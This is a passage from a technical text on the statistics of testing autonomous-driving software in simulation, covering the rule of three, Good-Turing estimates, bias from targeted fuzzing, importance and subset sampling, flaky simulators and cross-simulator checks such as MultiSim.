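(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs falls to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that after *n* such runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For a thousand runs, that limit is about 0.3%.

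The result applies only to the conditions from which the tester sampled the runs. If the tester sampled speeds and distances evenly across the test space, the result gives an upper bound on the share of that space where the system fails. If the tester sampled them as often as they occur in traffic, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate in that traffic. The runs also have to be independent. A thousand clips cut from ten drives share only ten routes and their surroundings, so they provide much weaker evidence than clips from a thousand drives.

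Unlike a grid, a random sample has a known chance of hitting a flaw that fills a given share of the test space. Apollo's flaw with the two boxes fills about 0.55% of its test space. A grid can miss it however often the tester repeats the same runs, but a random sample of 545 runs would have a 95% chance of hitting it, even if the tester didn't know the flaw existed.

The rule of three also shows how far simulation is from demonstrating the reliability that regulators and passengers might want. Li and colleagues put the required level at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation. Showing this would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of driving. A hundred simulators running in real time would need more than 340 years. They also cite a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock that demonstrating safety would take over 11 billion miles at a 95% significance level and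 80% power.

### Failure types seen only once

Most searches do find failures, so the rule of three no longer applies. A developer may then want to know whether the next run is likely to reveal a new type of failure. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple estimate for this kind of question:

probability that the next run shows a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of random runs and *f*₁ is the number of failure types that occurred exactly once. If 12 types each occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs, the probability that the next run reveals a new type is about 1.2%, so the tester can expect to wait about 83 runs for one.

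To see why this works, imagine that each of the 1,000 runs in turn had been the last. It would have shown a new type only if no other run showed the same type, which is true of 12 runs.

The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing. It is very unlikely that only one type is missing, with a probability of 1.2%, because 1,000 runs would almost certainly have found it. But 120 types that each occur once in 10,000 runs would also add up to 1.2%, and finding any particular one would take 10,000 runs on average.

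The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a type of failure. If any difference in input makes a separate type, every type occurs once and the formula returns the failure rate. If the tester groups failures by root cause, the formula estimates the chance of finding another fault, which is more useful but requires someone to diagnose every failure.

### Why targeted search spoils the estimate

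In targeted search, each result affects what runs next, so the runs aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose 3% of a test space fails because of fault A and a separate 0.5% fails because of fault B. A fuzzer starts with 100 random runs, finds A, and spends the other 900 runs near it. Only the first 100 runs could have hit B, and there is a 61% chance that they all missed it. With 1,000 random runs, that chance would be less than 1%.

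The fuzzer has seen A hundreds of times and nothing else, so no type has occurred exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new type is zero. That may be nearly right for the fuzzer's next run, but random runs would still hit B once in 200 tries. Likewise, AV-Fuzzer's 180 hours without a new type of crash may not mean that random runs would find none.

One remedy is to set aside part of the budget for random runs and base the estimate only on those. If 300 random runs produce no failures, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1%, however the targeted search used the rest of the budget.

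Importance sampling instead corrects for the choice of tests. The tester deliberately runs dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weights each result by how common the situation really is. Suppose cut-ins occur in 1% of drives, but the tester makes them half of 1,000 runs. Ten of the 500 cut-in runs fail and none of the other 500 do. The raw failure rate is 1%, but the weighted rate is

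0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.02%

This is a good way to measure the danger from cut-ins, but it can't replace runs in ordinary traffic. By the rule of three, 500 passed runs without a cut-in still allow a failure rate of up to 0.6% in such runs, which is 30 times the estimate. The method also requires knowing each situation's true probability and how likely the tester was to choose it. A genetic algorithm that builds new tests from its best results usually provides neither.

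Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare crash by breaking it into more common steps. If the ego vehicle comes within 5 metres of another car in 10% of runs, comes within 1 metre in 10% of those, and crashes in 5% of those, the probability of a crash is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%. Estimating each step takes far fewer runs than estimating the crash probability directly. But a crash that doesn't begin with a small gap to another car, such as Apollo's swerve into a wall, needs a different series of steps.

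### When random testing is faster

Random testing gives usable estimates, but it may test the same kind of situation many times. Böhme and Paul (2016), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated when it is still the faster choice. In their model, the inputs fall into groups in which either every input fails or every input passes. Random testing can hit a group repeatedly. An ideal systematic method tests each group at most once, but takes *c* times as long per test. Random testing reaches a given level of confidence sooner, on average, if

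*c* > 1 / (*e* × *x* × (1 − *x*))

where *x* is the share of inputs that the tester wants to show are correct and *e* is about 2.718. For 90% of the inputs, the limit is about 4.1, so a systematic method that takes five times as long per test loses to random testing, even though it never repeats itself. For 99% the limit rises to 37, because random testing wastes more and more runs on groups it has already tested.

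A systematic method can easily exceed such a limit when testing ordinary programs. If a random test takes a millisecond, an analysis that adds four milliseconds is already too slow for the 90% target. Driving tests take much longer, which leaves more time to choose each one. With runs of 30 seconds, a systematic method could spend up to 93 seconds on each choice and stay within the limit. In DriveFuzz, everything except the simulation took only 6% of the time.

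This doesn't mean that targeted search beats random testing on driving software. The ideal method is given the groups in advance, whereas a real fuzzer has to estimate them and often returns to the same one, as NSGA-II did with the valet-parking system. Even in the model, falling below the limit doesn't guarantee that the systematic method will do better than random testing. In Böhme and Paul's experiments, it sometimes had to be much faster than the limit to match random testing. They also propose starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once it is expected to find more errors per unit of time.

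### The rising price of each new bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same time may require doubling the number of machines again.

A fuzzer tends to find the common faults first. Suppose the most common fault in a driving system appears in one of 100 random runs, and each further fault is half as common as the last. At 30 seconds per run, the fifth fault takes about 13 hours to appear on average, and the tenth takes about 18 days. Finding the tenth in a day would take 18 simulators running in parallel, and finding the eleventh in a day would take 36.

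Neither study included a driving system, so these results are only a guide. Driving searches show a similar slowdown, but it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from rare faults and how much from fuzzers getting stuck. Random runs can't get stuck, so they would separate the two explanations.

### One pass may not settle even a tested case

When a simulator is flaky, even some of the tested cases remain uncertain. A test case that fails in 20% of its runs will pass a single run four times out of five, and will pass three runs in a row about half the time. The tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeating a whole 64-hour sweep 14 times would take 37 days.

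Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using two open-source simulators and five test setups. They found that flaky tests were common and could significantly change the results of randomised search. For example, a genetic algorithm might build several generations on a crash that wouldn't happen again if the same test were rerun.

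They also trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. In three of the setups, these reached F1 scores of 85%, 82% and 96%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that the classifier flags. A tester could use such a classifier to repeat only the flagged tests, but it would miss some flaky ones.

The simulator may run a different test case from the one listed. Foster and colleagues point out that CARLA can't place a pedestrian where another road user is already standing, so a test with 50 pedestrians may run with fewer. CARLA doesn't record how many it placed, so a test recorded as passed with 50 pedestrians may have been easier than the tester thinks.

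The driving software also adds variation. Apollo and Autoware can schedule their modules in different orders, which may change how they drive. In 2024, Li and colleagues turned off multithreading in Apollo and forced Autoware to run its modules in a fixed order so that their results would be repeatable. Those results apply to those settings. A vehicle running the ordinary version may respond differently to the same traffic.

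### Asking more than one simulator

Repeating a test in one simulator can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* introduces MultiSim, which runs each test case in two simulators during the search. It favours test cases whose scores are close to failure in both simulators and similar to each other. An earlier method, digital siblings, ran a separate search in each simulator and compared the results only at the end, so each search could spend many generations on failures that the other simulator didn't reproduce.

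The experiments used three lane-keeping systems and the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. A failure counted as valid if it didn't depend on the simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in a single simulator. More than half of the failures found in a single simulator may therefore be due more to that simulator than to the driving software.

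Running every test case in both simulators takes a lot of computing time, so one version of MultiSim uses a classifier to predict which cases the simulators will disagree on and skips them. This raised the median number of valid failures found and tended to shorten the time until the first one.

Agreement between simulators is a reasonable filter for failures, but it can discard real ones. If only one simulator models worn tyres or glare correctly, a failure that depends on them will appear only in that simulator. MultiSim also gives low priority to roads on which the car stays in its lane in both simulators, and nobody checks whether the car would fail on them in a third. The tests involved only lane-keeping, so they don't show how often simulators would agree about a collision in traffic, where a difference of a few centimetres can decide the outcome.
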